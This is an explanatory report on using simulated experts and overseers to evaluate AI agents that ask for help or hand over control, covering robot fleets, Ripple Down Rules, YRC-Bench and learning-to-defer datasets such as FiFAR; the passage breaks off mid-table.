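# Simulated experts as stand-ins for human or AI overseers in evaluations: what they can and cannot show

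## What is a simulated expert, and why is one used?

A simulated expert is a computer program that stands in for a human expert, or for a stronger AI system, while researchers train or test another system that will later work with the real one. Robotics offers a typical case. Companies such as Amazon, Waymo and Zoox run fleets of robots that hand control to remote human operators when they get stuck or run into danger, and a few operators have to look after many robots. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide the operators' time. They simulated 100 robots that were learning to walk or to turn a cube in a robotic hand, with ten supervisors to help them. Each supervisor was a program that could already do the task well. When the system assigned a supervisor to a robot, the supervisor steered the robot for at least five time steps, or reset it if it had fallen,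 and the whole fleet learned to imitate the steering.

A fleet of robots with human supervisors illustrates most of the subject's terms. A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's next action from what it observes, and today it is usually a neural network. A reward is a number that scores the result, here one point for each completed task. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize its total reward. The agent under test is called the novice, and the expert is better at the task than the novice. An overseer is a person or AI system that advises, corrects, judges or takes over from another system, so a robot operator is both expert and overseer. A cooperative policy is a rule for acting with a partner, including when to ask for help or hand over control. Its coordination policy decides at each step whether the novice or the expert acts. Hoque and colleagues propose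 a coordination policy that sends free supervisors first to fallen robots, then to robots that are unsure what to do, then to robots that are likely to fall. They score it by "return on human effort", roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the supervisor time used.

### Ways to build one

The software behind *Fleet-DAgger* accepts a trained policy, a planning algorithm or a person at a remote-control interface as the supervisor. Using either kind of program as the supervisor requires an assumption about real experts, and the assumption is different for each.

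A script is the simplest kind of simulated expert. Its author writes down what the operator does in each situation, or has a planner compute it, and so assumes that operators behave as the author expected. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control (2020)* shows how a detail of the script can affect the results. Its simulated operator kept trying to free a stuck robot for a set time before the run counted as a failure. The paper attributes part of one policy's advantage on a measure of "friendliness" to this time limit, which turned out to be longer than necessary. The simulation also left out the difficulty people have steering a robot from a distance, which was the main reason for giving them assistance.

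*Fleet-DAgger* used reinforcement learning to produce its supervisors. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) used it to produce an expert that taught a simulated car when to request a demonstration. The expert was trained for 20 million steps. During the car's first two training drives, it took over whenever the car's intended action differed too much from its own, and after that only when the car requested it. Using such an expert assumes that skill at the task is what matters and that people act in the way that earns the most reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with people and that they assume an expert who behaves correctly. That assumption is generous even for a program, since their expert succeeded in only 84% of its driving tests and 78% of its runs in a simple maze of rooms.

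Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy recorded human actions. A researcher with logs of operators at work could train a network to predict the operator's next move from the camera image, then use it in place of the operator. The network picks up habits that no script-writer would think of, but the method assumes that the recordings cover the situations that come up in the test. Often they do not, because each small error takes the clone further into states that the person never visited. In the driving study, one baseline policy cloned from 2,000 steps of the 84% expert succeeded in only 33% of the tests. More recordings would presumably have helped, and this clone copied a program rather than a person, but a clone of a human operator faces the same difficulty.

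When researchers know the right answer, they can simulate an expert by adding errors to it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) built advisers this way for an agent that learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill. They set how often each adviser gives advice and how often it replaces the best action with a wrong one. The "optimistic" adviser gives correct advice at every step. The "realistic" adviser's settings come from an earlier trial with people, who offered advice on 47.3% of steps and recommended the right action 94.9% of the time. (People who judged the agent's last action, instead of recommending the next, were right only 48.5% of the time.) The "pessimistic" adviser has half the realistic values. Synthetic experts for classification tasks are made the same way, by adding errors to the true labels. Although the error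 rates may come from people, the errors are placed at random, so they are as likely in an easy state as in a hard one, whereas people presumably make more mistakes where the task is hard.

The newest kind of simulated expert is a language model instructed to play a role. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) write a profile from a real session (the person's goal, constraints and manner, and when they would stop) and give it to a language model along with the conversation so far and the state of the files. The model then writes the user's next message or ends the session. Their program simulates a user, but a prompt can equally describe an expert. This assumes that the model will act with exactly the knowledge and patience described.

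### Why not use the real expert?

Researchers use simulated experts mostly because of the cost of human ones. *Fleet-DAgger* simulated ten supervisors, on call for 10,000 time steps in every run, and ran each allocation method three times in each environment where it was tested. Its experiment with real hardware had four robot arms, two people and 250 time steps. *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation* (Cao and Compton, 2005) also gives the cost of human expertise as the reason methods in its field had been so difficult to evaluate.

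Cai and colleagues' other reason for using a trained expert is that people vary from trial to trial. A program can behave the same way for every method under comparison, and *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI (2025)* lists this control, and the reproducible experiments it allows, among the main attractions of simulated users. Simulation is also safer where a late or clumsy takeover could injure someone. Researchers can set a simulated adviser's accuracy exactly, as Bignold and colleagues did by changing a number, which they could not do with a human. A program also gives an answer at every step, even when it is not in charge. Cai and colleagues used this to measure how often the novice departed from the expert in dangerous moments, including when the novice had not asked for help.

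*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning (2021)* recommends using simulated advisers early in a project to save time and get a first idea of the outcome. It also reports that results with them can differ from results with human users, and that researchers had not yet worked out which features of human feedback cause the difference.

### The Ripple Down Rules experiments

The idea of a simulated expert predates today's robots and language models. In the 1990s, researchers in knowledge acquisition, which means getting a specialist's knowledge into a program, had too few specialists to test their methods on. In one of these methods, Ripple Down Rules, the specialist corrects the program's rules case by case instead of writing them in advance. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the specialist states the right one and looks at a "difference list" of the features that distinguish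 the present case from an earlier case that the program has stored. The specialist then picks the conditions of a new rule from this list. A later version allowed several conclusions per case, and in that version the new rule had to exclude a whole set of stored cases. This raised the question of whether the specialist would have too many difference lists to work through.

In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton replaced the human specialist with rules that a machine-learning program had found in three data sets (chess endgames, tic-tac-toe positions and thyroid tests). Whenever the system being built disagreed with this simulated expert, the expert chose conditions from the difference list that it had also used in its own reasoning about the case. They tested experts of varying competence. The "Total" expert used all of its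 reasoning, two "Partial" experts used a single condition each, and the "None" expert picked at random. All except "None" built systems about as accurate as the machine-learning program itself, and on average they needed between two and seven difference lists for a new rule. The random expert never needed more than 19.

The researchers ran no statistical tests, and they expected a real specialist to do better than the simulated one, because the simulated expert often found no overlap between its reasoning and the difference list and then had to guess. On the thyroid data, a "Partial" expert even beat the "Total" one under the older version of the method, which the researchers took as a sign of how weak simulated experts are compared with human ones. The result also means that the levels of expertise were not a scale of human skill, since a specialist who knows more does not simply put more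 conditions into a rule.

A companion study is closer to the case of robots that hand over control. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues had the program issue a warning, in effect a request for help, whenever a case contained a value it had not yet encountered on the same path through its rules. With a simulated expert and 21,822 thyroid cases, the program gave no warning for 8% of its errors. In an earlier study, in which a human expert rebuilt some 600 rules by hand, it had missed none. Compton and colleagues attribute the difference to the human expert's superiority. They may be right, but the data also differed. The earlier records held many more irrelevant measurements, which gave more chances for an unfamiliar value. The program gave needless warnings in about 40% of those cases, against roughly 15% in the simulated study,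 and a program that warns more often will miss fewer errors whichever kind of expert is used.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Even this imperfect pair of studies is unusual, because few researchers have tried the same help-seeking method with both a simulated expert and a real one. Most comparisons between simulated and real partners concern teammates in games or users in conversations. Results from simulated teammates and users are only indirect evidence for this report, which is about simulated parties that help, take over or oversee.

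Teammates, users and experts differ in what they contribute. A teammate works alongside the agent, often with similar skill, and the two must avoid getting in each other's way. A user brings a goal and some private information, and may be unable to do the task. An expert matters most in the situations where the novice fails. A simulated expert therefore has to match a real one in how good its help is in those situations, how quickly the help comes and the penalty for asking. A simulated overseer must also match a real one in whether it notices an error at all. A simulated user who reveals every requirement in the first message makes an assistant look too good, a problem with no close counterpart for a simulated robot operator. But an agent can adapt to the quirks of any partner it trains with, including an expert. Only direct evidence can settle how large that effect is for experts.

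### Four conclusions, four kinds of likeness

A study with a simulated expert may conclude that a method can work at all, that method A beats method B, that a policy will reach a given score, or that a policy has a given fault. How the simulated expert must resemble the real one depends on the claim.

To show that a method can work, the simulated expert only has to meet the method's conditions, such as acting sensibly whenever it has control. The result is useful if real experts come close to meeting those conditions. The experiments of Kang and colleagues are strongest as evidence of this kind, because even random choices kept the number of difference lists within bounds, and a real specialist is unlikely to choose worse than at random.

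Comparisons need more, and a little notation makes clear how much. Write J(π, e) for the average reward that a cooperative policy π earns with the real expert e, and J(π, ê) for its average reward with the simulated expert ê. The simulation gap is the difference between them:

G(π) = J(π, ê) − J(π, e)

The real lead of A over B is therefore the simulated lead minus (G(A) − G(B)), so the ranking can be right even when both scores are badly wrong. If the simulation inflates A by 30 points and B by 25, a simulated lead of ten points shrinks to five. The ranking is less reliable when a method benefits from something only the simulated expert has, such as consistency. When Hoque and colleagues moved to real arms and real people, their method kept its lead, but only "by a small margin". They suggest that its measure of uncertainty suits a program that always makes the same choice better than people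 who pick freely among equally good moves. The task had also changed, from walking and handling objects to pushing a block, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shrinkage was due to the people. The method of Cai and colleagues may have the same problem, since it treats a large difference between the car's action and the expert's as a reason to ask for help.

Zhou and colleagues tested six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and the one that best recovered the reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users. This evidence is indirect because it concerns simulated users, but the same mismatch can occur with simulated experts.

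A claim about a score is the most demanding of the four, because G(π) itself has to be close to zero, and anything about the expert that affects the reward can change G(π). *Interactive Visual Gym (2026)* illustrates this indirectly with an experiment that kept one assistant fixed in a simulated kitchen and changed only the language model that played the user. The assistant finished in time in 21% to 29% of the episodes with three of the models, but in only 2.2% with the fourth. Real experts differ too. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention (2026)* found that novice operators stepped in early, while more experienced ones waited until the robot met an obstacle. The effect of expertise was modest compared with that of the scenario, but a perfect copy of one operator would still predict the score only for that kind of operator.

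To reveal a fault in a policy, a simulated expert needs to resemble real experts only in letting the situation arise in which the policy fails. Compton and colleagues examined by hand 47 of the thyroid errors that had passed without a warning, and in nearly all of them the results were almost normal. Several slightly raised values together called for a different conclusion, but the program checked each value separately and found none of them unusual. A better expert might have reduced the number of such cases, as the authors acknowledge, but no expert could have made that check sensitive to combinations. A policy that shows no fault with a simulated expert may still have one, because it may never have met the situations that a slower or less predictable human partner would have led it into.

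## How is a help-seeking policy tested against a simulated expert?

YRC-Bench (short for "Yield and Request Control") is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with the software to run them, for agents that can hand control to an expert and take it back. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (February 2025), where they studied a hard case in which the agent never interacts with the expert during training. The revised version, published in a journal that November as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this case YRC-0. The experimental details and numbers given here come from the February version, and the revision may have changed some of them.

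In these experiments the simulated expert takes over from the agent, so the evidence is direct. But every expert was a program written or trained for the purpose, so the results cannot show the size of the simulation gap. They do show how researchers build such a test and how much they can check without a real expert.

### Novice, expert and coordination policy

In DoorKey, one of the benchmark's tasks, an agent on a grid has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The novice learns on a grid of 5 × 5 squares and then faces one of 8 × 8. On the larger grid it has the help of an expert that has mastered it. The coordination policy's choice between the two at time step t is:

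x_t = μ(s_t, φ_t), where x_t is either "novice" or "expert"

μ is the coordination policy, s_t is the current state, and φ_t is information from inside the novice's neural network, such as the probabilities it gives to possible moves. The policy may also choose at random, with odds that depend on s_t and φ_t. φ_t lets the policy respond to signs that the novice is unsure, but the policy receives no such information about the expert. Danesh and colleagues treat the expert as a black box because nobody can inspect a person's reasoning and a company may offer its AI system only through a limited interface.

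The policy decides again at each step, so it also determines when the expert's turn ends. In the earlier work that Danesh and colleagues build on, the agent could choose only when to ask.

YRC-0 is hard because the developer must choose a coordination policy before either the harder tasks or the expert is available. The training tasks offer little guidance, since the novice has mastered them and needs no help there. The expert's moves can also lead to positions that the novice would never have reached alone, and the novice may then have to continue from there.

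The benchmark takes its 19 environments from three existing collections:

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks | Simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (finding a way through a grid) | 3 | Small or simple grids | Larger grids | Policy trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen (video games with generated levels) | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels | Policy trained on the test tasks |
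| CLIPort (a robot arm that follows instructions) | 5 | Familiar shapes and colours | New shapes and colours | Hand-written program |

### Where the experts come from

For MiniGrid and Procgen, Danesh and colleagues trained the experts on the test tasks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, until performance stopped improving. They trained the novices with the same algorithm on the training tasks, so the expert is roughly what the novice would have become if it had trained on the test tasks. For CLIPort, the expert is a rule-based program written for each task, which they call an oracle, and the novice is a network that learned from 100 demonstrations.

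All of these experts act as soon as the coordination policy calls on them, and give control back whenever the policy requires it. Real experts also make mistakes and answer late, which the next section covers. A less obvious weakness is that a PPO expert learned by playing whole games alone, so a novice that has made mistakes for thirty steps may hand over a position that the expert never met in training. Nothing in the method ensures that the expert can recover from it. A person who takes over a robot in an awkward position has a similar problem, but there is no reason to expect the person and the simulated expert to fail in the same positions.

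The software also lets researchers set the expert's competence, so they can check how much a result depends on it. For the main comparison, however, Danesh and colleagues describe one kind of expert per environment, either the fully trained policy or the oracle.

### The price of help

If help were free, the best policy would usually be to let the expert do everything. YRC-Bench therefore subtracts a charge from the reward at each step where the expert acts:

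r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · R̄ · [1 if the expert acts, otherwise 0]

R(s_t, a_t) is the ordinary reward for the action. R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns when it does the test tasks alone, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the penalty for using help.

Suppose the expert alone earns a return (total reward per episode) of 10 over 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With a cost weight of 0.5, each expert step subtracts 0.1 from the score. A policy that earns 9 and uses the expert for 20 steps scores 9 − 2 = 7. A policy that always asks earns 10 but uses the expert for all 50 steps, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5.

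The February version omits the term in square brackets. As printed, the formula would subtract the query penalty at all 50 steps, whoever acted, so the policy that earned 9 would score 4 and asking less often would not reduce the penalty. This must be a mistake, since the surrounding text describes a penalty for querying the expert. The *Problem setting* documentation for duo-ai, a related software package, includes the term.

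Users will differ in how much they value an expert's time, so Danesh and colleagues test the policy at six weights for that time, from 1/6 to 1. They plot the average score against the weight and use the area under the curve as the final result. The table extends the example to a novice that earns 6 without help.

| Policy | Return | Expert steps | Score at α = 1/6 | Score at α = 1/2 | Score at α = 1 | Area |
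|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for 20 steps | 9 | 20 | 8.3 | 7 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Always asks | 10 | 50 | 8.3 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Never asks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 |

The selective policy has the largest area, but the novice does better alone when help is most expensive. A developer who knows what an operator's time costs should therefore compare the policies by their scores at that price, not by their areas.

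The charge also depends on the expert. If researchers replaced the expert in the example with one that earns only 5 over 50 steps, the same cost weight would halve the charge for each request. If researchers compare a simulated expert with a real one without keeping the charge per step fixed, the score will change because both the help and the charge are different.

Handing over is free in this formula, however often it happens. duo-ai adds a second charge each time control passes from one agent to the other, and the difference can be large. Suppose the 20 expert steps in the example come in ten separate turns of two steps, with 20 changes of control. With a weight of 0.5 on this second charge as well, the changes cost another 2 points and the score drops from 7 to 5, no better than always asking. A single turn of 20 steps would cost only 0.2 points more than before. Human operators need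 time to understand a situation before they can help, so a policy that calls them for two steps at a time would be of little use, whatever its score. (Hoque and colleagues avoided this in their robot fleet by setting a minimum length for each turn.)

YRC-Bench scores a request for help only by its effect on the reward, while HiL-Bench, a Scale Labs benchmark for AI coding agents, also scores the precision of the questions.

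### Choosing a policy without the expert

Danesh and colleagues divide every method into a proposer, which produces candidate policies, and a validator, which predicts how well each will do in the test so that the developer can pick one.

Most of the proposers are simple. One calls the expert at random, and its candidates are different fixed probabilities of calling at each step. Five others compute a confidence score from the novice's output, such as the probability of its most probable move or the margin between its top two moves, and call the expert when the score falls below a threshold. Their candidates are 11 thresholds spread over the range of scores from trial runs. Another proposer uses an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what familiar inputs look like, and calls the expert when an input is too far from them.

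Any of these methods needs a validator, but the developer can't test a policy directly without the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore use a "simulated validator" that runs on the training tasks. The novice has mastered these tasks, so it can stand in for the expert, while a weakened copy of it stands in for the novice. If this works, the weakened copy is as poor at the training tasks as the real novice will be at the test tasks, and a policy that divides the work well between the weakened copy and the novice will also divide it well between the novice and the real expert.

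The main text describes the weakened copy as trained on fewer tasks. According to the appendix, the researchers halved the amount of training in MiniGrid and Procgen but kept the full range of tasks, and in CLIPort they used 10 demonstrations instead of 100.

The weakness of the copy has to be about right. If it plays too well, help will look less valuable than it is, and the validator will favour policies that ask too seldom. If it plays too badly, the validator will favour policies that ask too often. Danesh and colleagues wanted the copy's return on the training tasks to equal the novice's return on the test tasks, but this would have taken too much computing for so many environments. They settled for two looser conditions:

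- The copy's return on the training tasks is at most five times the novice's return on the test tasks.
- The copy's return on the training tasks is at most half the novice's return on the same tasks.

If a novice earns 10 on the training tasks and 2 on the test tasks, the copy would ideally earn 2. The first condition allows the copy to earn up to 10 and the second up to 5, so a copy that earned 5, two and a half times the target, would pass. Neither condition sets a minimum, so a copy that earned almost nothing would also pass.

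To apply the first condition, the developer must already know how well the novice does on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, arguing that nobody could predict test performance without some idea of how much harder the test will be. That is reasonable, but it means the method needs some data from the new setting. The developer could get it by letting the novice try the new tasks alone, if failure would do little harm. Where failure is dangerous, and help therefore matters most, the developer may have to guess.

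### What the experiments found

In the February version, Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained and tested more than 2,600 policies. That total is consistent with one policy for each combination of method, environment and cost weight (23 × 19 × 6 = 2,622), so it seems that each method could choose a new policy for each weight.

No method was best in more than three environments. The surprise was random asking, which beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Danesh and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that complex coordination strategies are superior. The way they tuned the random method may explain part of it. Suppose that in the worked example the return rises evenly from 6, when the novice never asks, to 10, when it always does. If it asks with probability p, its score is

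6 + p(4 − 10α)

The best choice is to always ask when the cost weight is below 0.4 and to never ask when it is above 0.4. "Random" asking therefore becomes a fixed rule at each cost weight, either always asking or never asking. Its area is about 5.3, close to the 5.6 of the policy that asks selectively. Real tasks will not behave this neatly, but the example shows how a method that ignores the situation can score well on this metric.

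Danesh and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for their validator. One is that methods using it came first in 14 of the 19 environments, against three fixed rules that need no validator: always ask, never ask, and toss a coin at every step. This evidence is weaker than it looks because 13 of the 16 methods seem to have used the validator, counting seven versions of the anomaly detector with different inputs. If all 16 had been equally likely to win, those 13 would have won about 15 environments on average. Counting the detector as one method lowers the expected number to about 13, which is still close to the observed 14. Fixed rules won the other five environments, even though the method that asks at random, with a probability chosen by the validator, could have copied "always ask" or "never ask" exactly. Either the validator chose the wrong probability there or the differences were within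 the noise.

The second kind of evidence is better. For each environment, the researchers took the best method that used the simulated validator and replaced that validator with an oracle validator, which tests the candidates with the actual novice and expert on tasks like those in the final test. This helped little in most environments. The notable exceptions were two Procgen games, bossfight and coinrun.

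Replacing the proposer made more difference. Danesh and colleagues used PPO to train coordination policies directly on the test tasks with the expert present, which no real entrant could do. An oracle with these policies as its candidates did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. The gap was widest in CLIPort. On a task that involved packing pairs of objects into boxes, the worst version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. On the other four CLIPort tasks, even the worst version led by 20.9% to 40.3%. The ordinary methods came close to the oracle in only three environments. One was LavaGap, where the agent dies if it steps into lava. Danesh and colleagues think the novice's confidence there differs clearly between dangerous and safe moves.

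They conclude that current methods search too narrow a range of policies. A single threshold on a single measure of confidence cannot express a rule such as "ask near the door, but only before you have the key". This is probably right, but the oracle also had the advantage of training with the same expert used in the test, so some of its lead may come from adapting to that expert's behaviour. It is an open question how much of the lead would remain with a different expert.

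One finding about the novice is less exposed to this problem. In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did better when its input included the raw observation of the environment as well as signals from inside the novice. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone does not develop a useful internal signal of when it needs help. If so, the signal will be missing regardless of who the expert is.

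The comparison between confidence thresholds and the anomaly detector deserves more caution. The thresholds did significantly better in 10 environments, and the researchers advise practitioners to reconsider the assumption that complex detectors are better. But they ran the detector with its default settings, and the appendix describes its rule backwards, with the expert taking over when the anomaly score is *low*. That may be only a writing error, but if the code used the same rule, the detector had little chance of doing well.

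### How far the validator can be trusted

The small gain from an oracle validator is the benchmark's most encouraging result for anyone who has to choose a policy before the expert is available, but it comes from a favourable selection of cases. Danesh and colleagues left out several environments in which they could not make a weakened copy that met their conditions, and they report in a footnote that the simulated validator performed poorly in many of these. The result therefore applies to settings where the imitation was already known to be fairly close, and a developer can only tell whether a setting is like this by measuring the novice on the new tasks.

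For the oracle comparison, the researchers also used whichever method had done best in each environment with the simulated validator. A method is more likely to do best where the validator happened to choose well for it, which leaves less for an oracle to improve. A developer who must pick a method in advance could therefore lose more performance from a poor validator than the comparison suggests.

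The short list of candidates may also have helped. With 11 thresholds to choose from, several of them probably about equally good, a rough prediction is enough to avoid a bad choice. The validator would be less reliable for choosing among the richer policies that Danesh and colleagues recommend, because a search through thousands of candidates is more likely to find one that does well only in the simulation.

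A copy can meet the conditions and still mislead, as it did in bossfight and coinrun. The conditions compare only average returns, and two agents with the same average can fail in different places. A half-trained network is presumably unsure much of the time, whereas a fully trained one in an unfamiliar setting can be confident and wrong. A threshold that works for the half-trained network could therefore fail to call the expert when the fully trained one needs help. The February version does not establish whether this happened in the two games.

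Danesh and colleagues checked their validator against another simulated expert, so they could not measure the simulation gap, which requires a real one. They chose policies with the novice acting as the expert and tested them with a different simulated expert. This cross-simulator test can expose a policy that works with only one partner. But in MiniGrid and Procgen, both partners came from the same algorithm, acted without delay and had mastered their own tasks, so any weakness they shared would have gone unnoticed.

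CLIPort is a slightly harder check because its expert was a trained network instead of a hand-written program. None of its five tasks was among the notable exceptions, which is some evidence that the validator can still work when the kind of expert changes. If the network was trained on demonstrations from the same program, the change was smaller than it appears. A human expert would still be very different from a program.

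The researchers calculated the error bars by repeatedly sampling from 1,600 episodes at each cost weight, so these show how much the score varies from episode to episode with the same novice and expert. They don't show how much the score would change with another expert, which is likely to be the larger uncertainty for deployment.

### Why no people took part

Many benchmarks use human performance as the upper bound. Danesh and colleagues decided against it because a person would find it hard to tell when an AI agent needs help. The *Skyline* page of duo-ai's documentation explains that an agent may not perceive the world as people do, so a situation that looks easy to a person may be hard for the agent, and vice versa. A human coordinator would therefore call the expert at the wrong times and set the bound too low. The coordinator trained with PPO on the test tasks is cheaper and probably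 better, although PPO does not guarantee the best possible policy.

This argument applies only to people as *coordinators*, who decide when the agent should get help, and not to people as *experts*, who give the help. The researchers' reasons for not using human experts are the usual ones of cost, risk and complexity. The size of the evaluation supports these reasons, since 1,600 episodes for each of some 2,600 policies comes to about 4.2 million episodes, more than any team of human experts could be on call for. Testing two or three finalist policies with people would be feasible, but the study didn't include such a test.

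Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts "may not fully capture the variability and cognitive biases of human operators". They also list other limitations. Real-world changes may be more complex than a larger grid or a harder level. The tasks come in separate episodes, so the benchmark does not cover an agent that works with the same expert for months while conditions change. The penalty for asking for help is fixed, although in practice the burden on the expert varies with the time and the situation. Interrupting an operator with nine other robots waiting is more disruptive than interrupting one with none, and a policy tuned to a constant penalty cannot take this into account.

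## What changes when real experts err, tire or answer late?

YRC-Bench's simulated experts act immediately, never tire and carry the same penalty at every step. Real experts are slower and less consistent, and they may do badly on the same cases as the novice. Whether these differences change how a policy is judged depends on when asking for help is worthwhile. The evidence is direct because it comes from real and simulated experts who decide cases for a novice or steer it out of trouble.

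### When asking pays

Take a task in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, while each request for help costs c. In case x, the novice is right with probability n(x) and the expert with probability e(x). On average, the novice scores n(x) if it answers alone and e(x) − c if it asks. It should therefore ask when

e(x) − n(x) > c

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) gives the version without a cost, in which each case goes to whoever is most likely to be right. The same rule works for a robot that acts over many steps if expected future reward replaces the two probabilities.

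The rule requires the expert's accuracy in each kind of case, and two experts with the same average can differ widely there. Suppose that asking costs 0.2 and that the novice and two possible experts have these chances of being right:

| Cases | Share of all cases | Novice | Simulated expert | Real expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 84% | 90% | 90% |

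Neither expert is worth asking about easy cases. On hard cases, the simulated expert's lead over the novice is 50 percentage points, well above the price of 20, but the real expert's lead is only 18. The average scores are:

- Never asking: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84
- Asking the simulated expert about hard cases: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.90
- Asking the real expert about hard cases: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × (0.58 − 0.20) = 0.836

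In simulation, asking about hard cases looks like a clear improvement, but with the real expert it is slightly worse than never asking. This reversal occurs whenever the penalty for asking is between 0.18 and 0.50. Below 0.18, asking helps with both experts, but the simulation still overstates the benefit. At a penalty of 0.1, for instance, asking adds 0.08 with the simulated expert and only 0.016 with the real one.

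The simulation gap of the policy that asks about hard cases is the share of cases it asks about times the difference in the experts' accuracy on those cases, or 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.58) = 0.064. A policy that always asks has no gap, because it scores 0.70 with either expert. A researcher who checked the simulated expert by giving both experts the whole task would therefore find the same accuracy and miss the gap on hard cases.

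Labels from real people show that an overall average can hide large differences between cases. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often humans were right than the model on the cases a system passed to them, which is the average of e(x) − n(x) over those cases. When people labelled every case in a set of small photographs and a set of tweets checked for hate speech, they were right only about two percentage points more often than the model. On the tenth of cases that the best system passed on, their lead was 27 points for the photographs and 30 for the tweets. For chest X-rays, the benefit of passing cases to a human was clear for male patients but not for female ones. For pictures of galaxies, people did worse than the model unless the system passed on only a few cases, and even then their lead was too small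 to be statistically reliable.

The verdict can also depend on how a study penalizes asking for help. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) add a consultation fee to the loss and then rescale it, so that a wrong answer has a loss of 1 whoever gives it. In effect, the fee adds to the loss only when the expert is right. If the fee in the example were 0.2 before rescaling, the real expert's help on a hard case would be worth 0.58 / 1.2, or about 0.48, which is more than the novice's 0.40, so asking would be worthwhile after all.

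### Simulated experts in learning to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which cases a classifier should decide and which it should hand to a person. An older approach, rejection learning, hands over the cases the classifier is unsure about. Because it ignores e(x), it would send hard cases to the real expert in the example and get worse results. Learning to defer takes the person's accuracy into account, but this requires records of human decisions, and many methods need a decision from every expert on every training case.

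In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) knew of only two public datasets of human decisions suitable for training a system to assign cases among several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays. The other has 1,471 tweets, labelled by 170 workers who averaged about 87 tweets each. Most researchers therefore add simulated experts to a standard dataset.

In one popular design, which Mozannar and Sontag used in 2020, the expert is always right on some classes and guesses at random on the others. With ten classes of photographs, an expert who knows five is right on all the pictures in those classes and on 10% of the rest, or 55% overall. Dang and colleagues use the same design for news articles in four classes. Each of their three experts starts out knowing two classes perfectly and guessing on the other two.

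Alves and colleagues object in both papers that these experts' skill depends on a single feature of the case or on none. A method can succeed with them even if it couldn't learn a person's subtler strengths and weaknesses. The system also needs a good idea of a photograph's class to know whether the expert is reliable on it, even though the class is what it would ask the expert for.

Another design uses a classifier as the expert. Madras and colleagues, who introduced learning to defer in 2018, trained the expert with the same algorithm as the main classifier and gave it some extra information. Alves and colleagues rejected this approach for FiFAR because two models with the same algorithm and mostly the same data may agree artificially often. Such an expert will tend to fail where the novice fails, so help will look less valuable than it is if people fail elsewhere. Random errors will make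 help look more valuable than it is if people also struggle with the novice's hard cases. Both distortions can occur even when the simulated expert's average accuracy matches that of real experts.

A third approach makes the probability of an error depend on the details of the case, on the argument that people err more often on difficult cases. But someone has to choose that relationship, and the choice is hard to check without human records, which were missing when the simulation was chosen.

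### The FiFAR fraud analysts

FiFAR is a dataset from Feedzai, a company that works on fraud detection, and it is a detailed example of case-dependent errors. It starts from a million synthetic applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones and labelled as legitimate or fraudulent. Alves and colleagues added the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Each analyst's chances of error follow two formulas:

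P(rejects a legitimate application) = σ(β₀ − α · s(x))

P(accepts a fraudulent application) = σ(β₁ + α · s(x))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The score s(x) is a weighted sum of the application's features and a fraud-detection model's rating of it, with weights that differ between analysts. β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how strongly errors vary from case to case. Because the formulas give probabilities, an analyst can decide two similar cases differently, as people do.

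The signs in front of α are opposite, so whatever makes an analyst less likely to reject a legitimate application also makes them more likely to accept a fraudulent one. The score therefore acts as a measure of leniency, and no kind of application makes these analysts more prone to both errors. A real analyst who finds an application ambiguous may be more likely to err whether it is fraudulent or not. FiFAR's errors depend on the case, but they do not follow its difficulty in the way the argument for such errors suggests.

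The analysts come in four groups. "Standard" analysts use about twelve features and the model's rating. "Sparse" analysts use fewer features, "model-agreeing" analysts rely heavily on the rating, and "unfair" analysts wrongly reject more applications from older customers. Each analyst can review only a limited number of cases per batch, and in some scenarios half the team is absent.

Alves and colleagues used the team to compare three ways of assigning cases. All of them pass suspicious applications to the analysts until their quotas are full. The first shares the cases out at random. The others train a model to predict each analyst's errors. One of these goes through the batch case by case and picks the best analyst still available, and the other optimizes the whole batch at once. The score is a loss in which a missed fraud counts about 19 times as much as a false alarm. The fraud-detection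 model alone has a loss of 918. With batches of 250, half of each batch open to review and nobody absent, the losses were as follows (lower is better):

| Analysts | Random assignment | Case by case | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 759 | 790 | 765 |
| Standard | 739 | 773 | 782 |
| Sparse | 752 | 738 | 737 |
| Model-agreeing | 815 | 900 | 783 |
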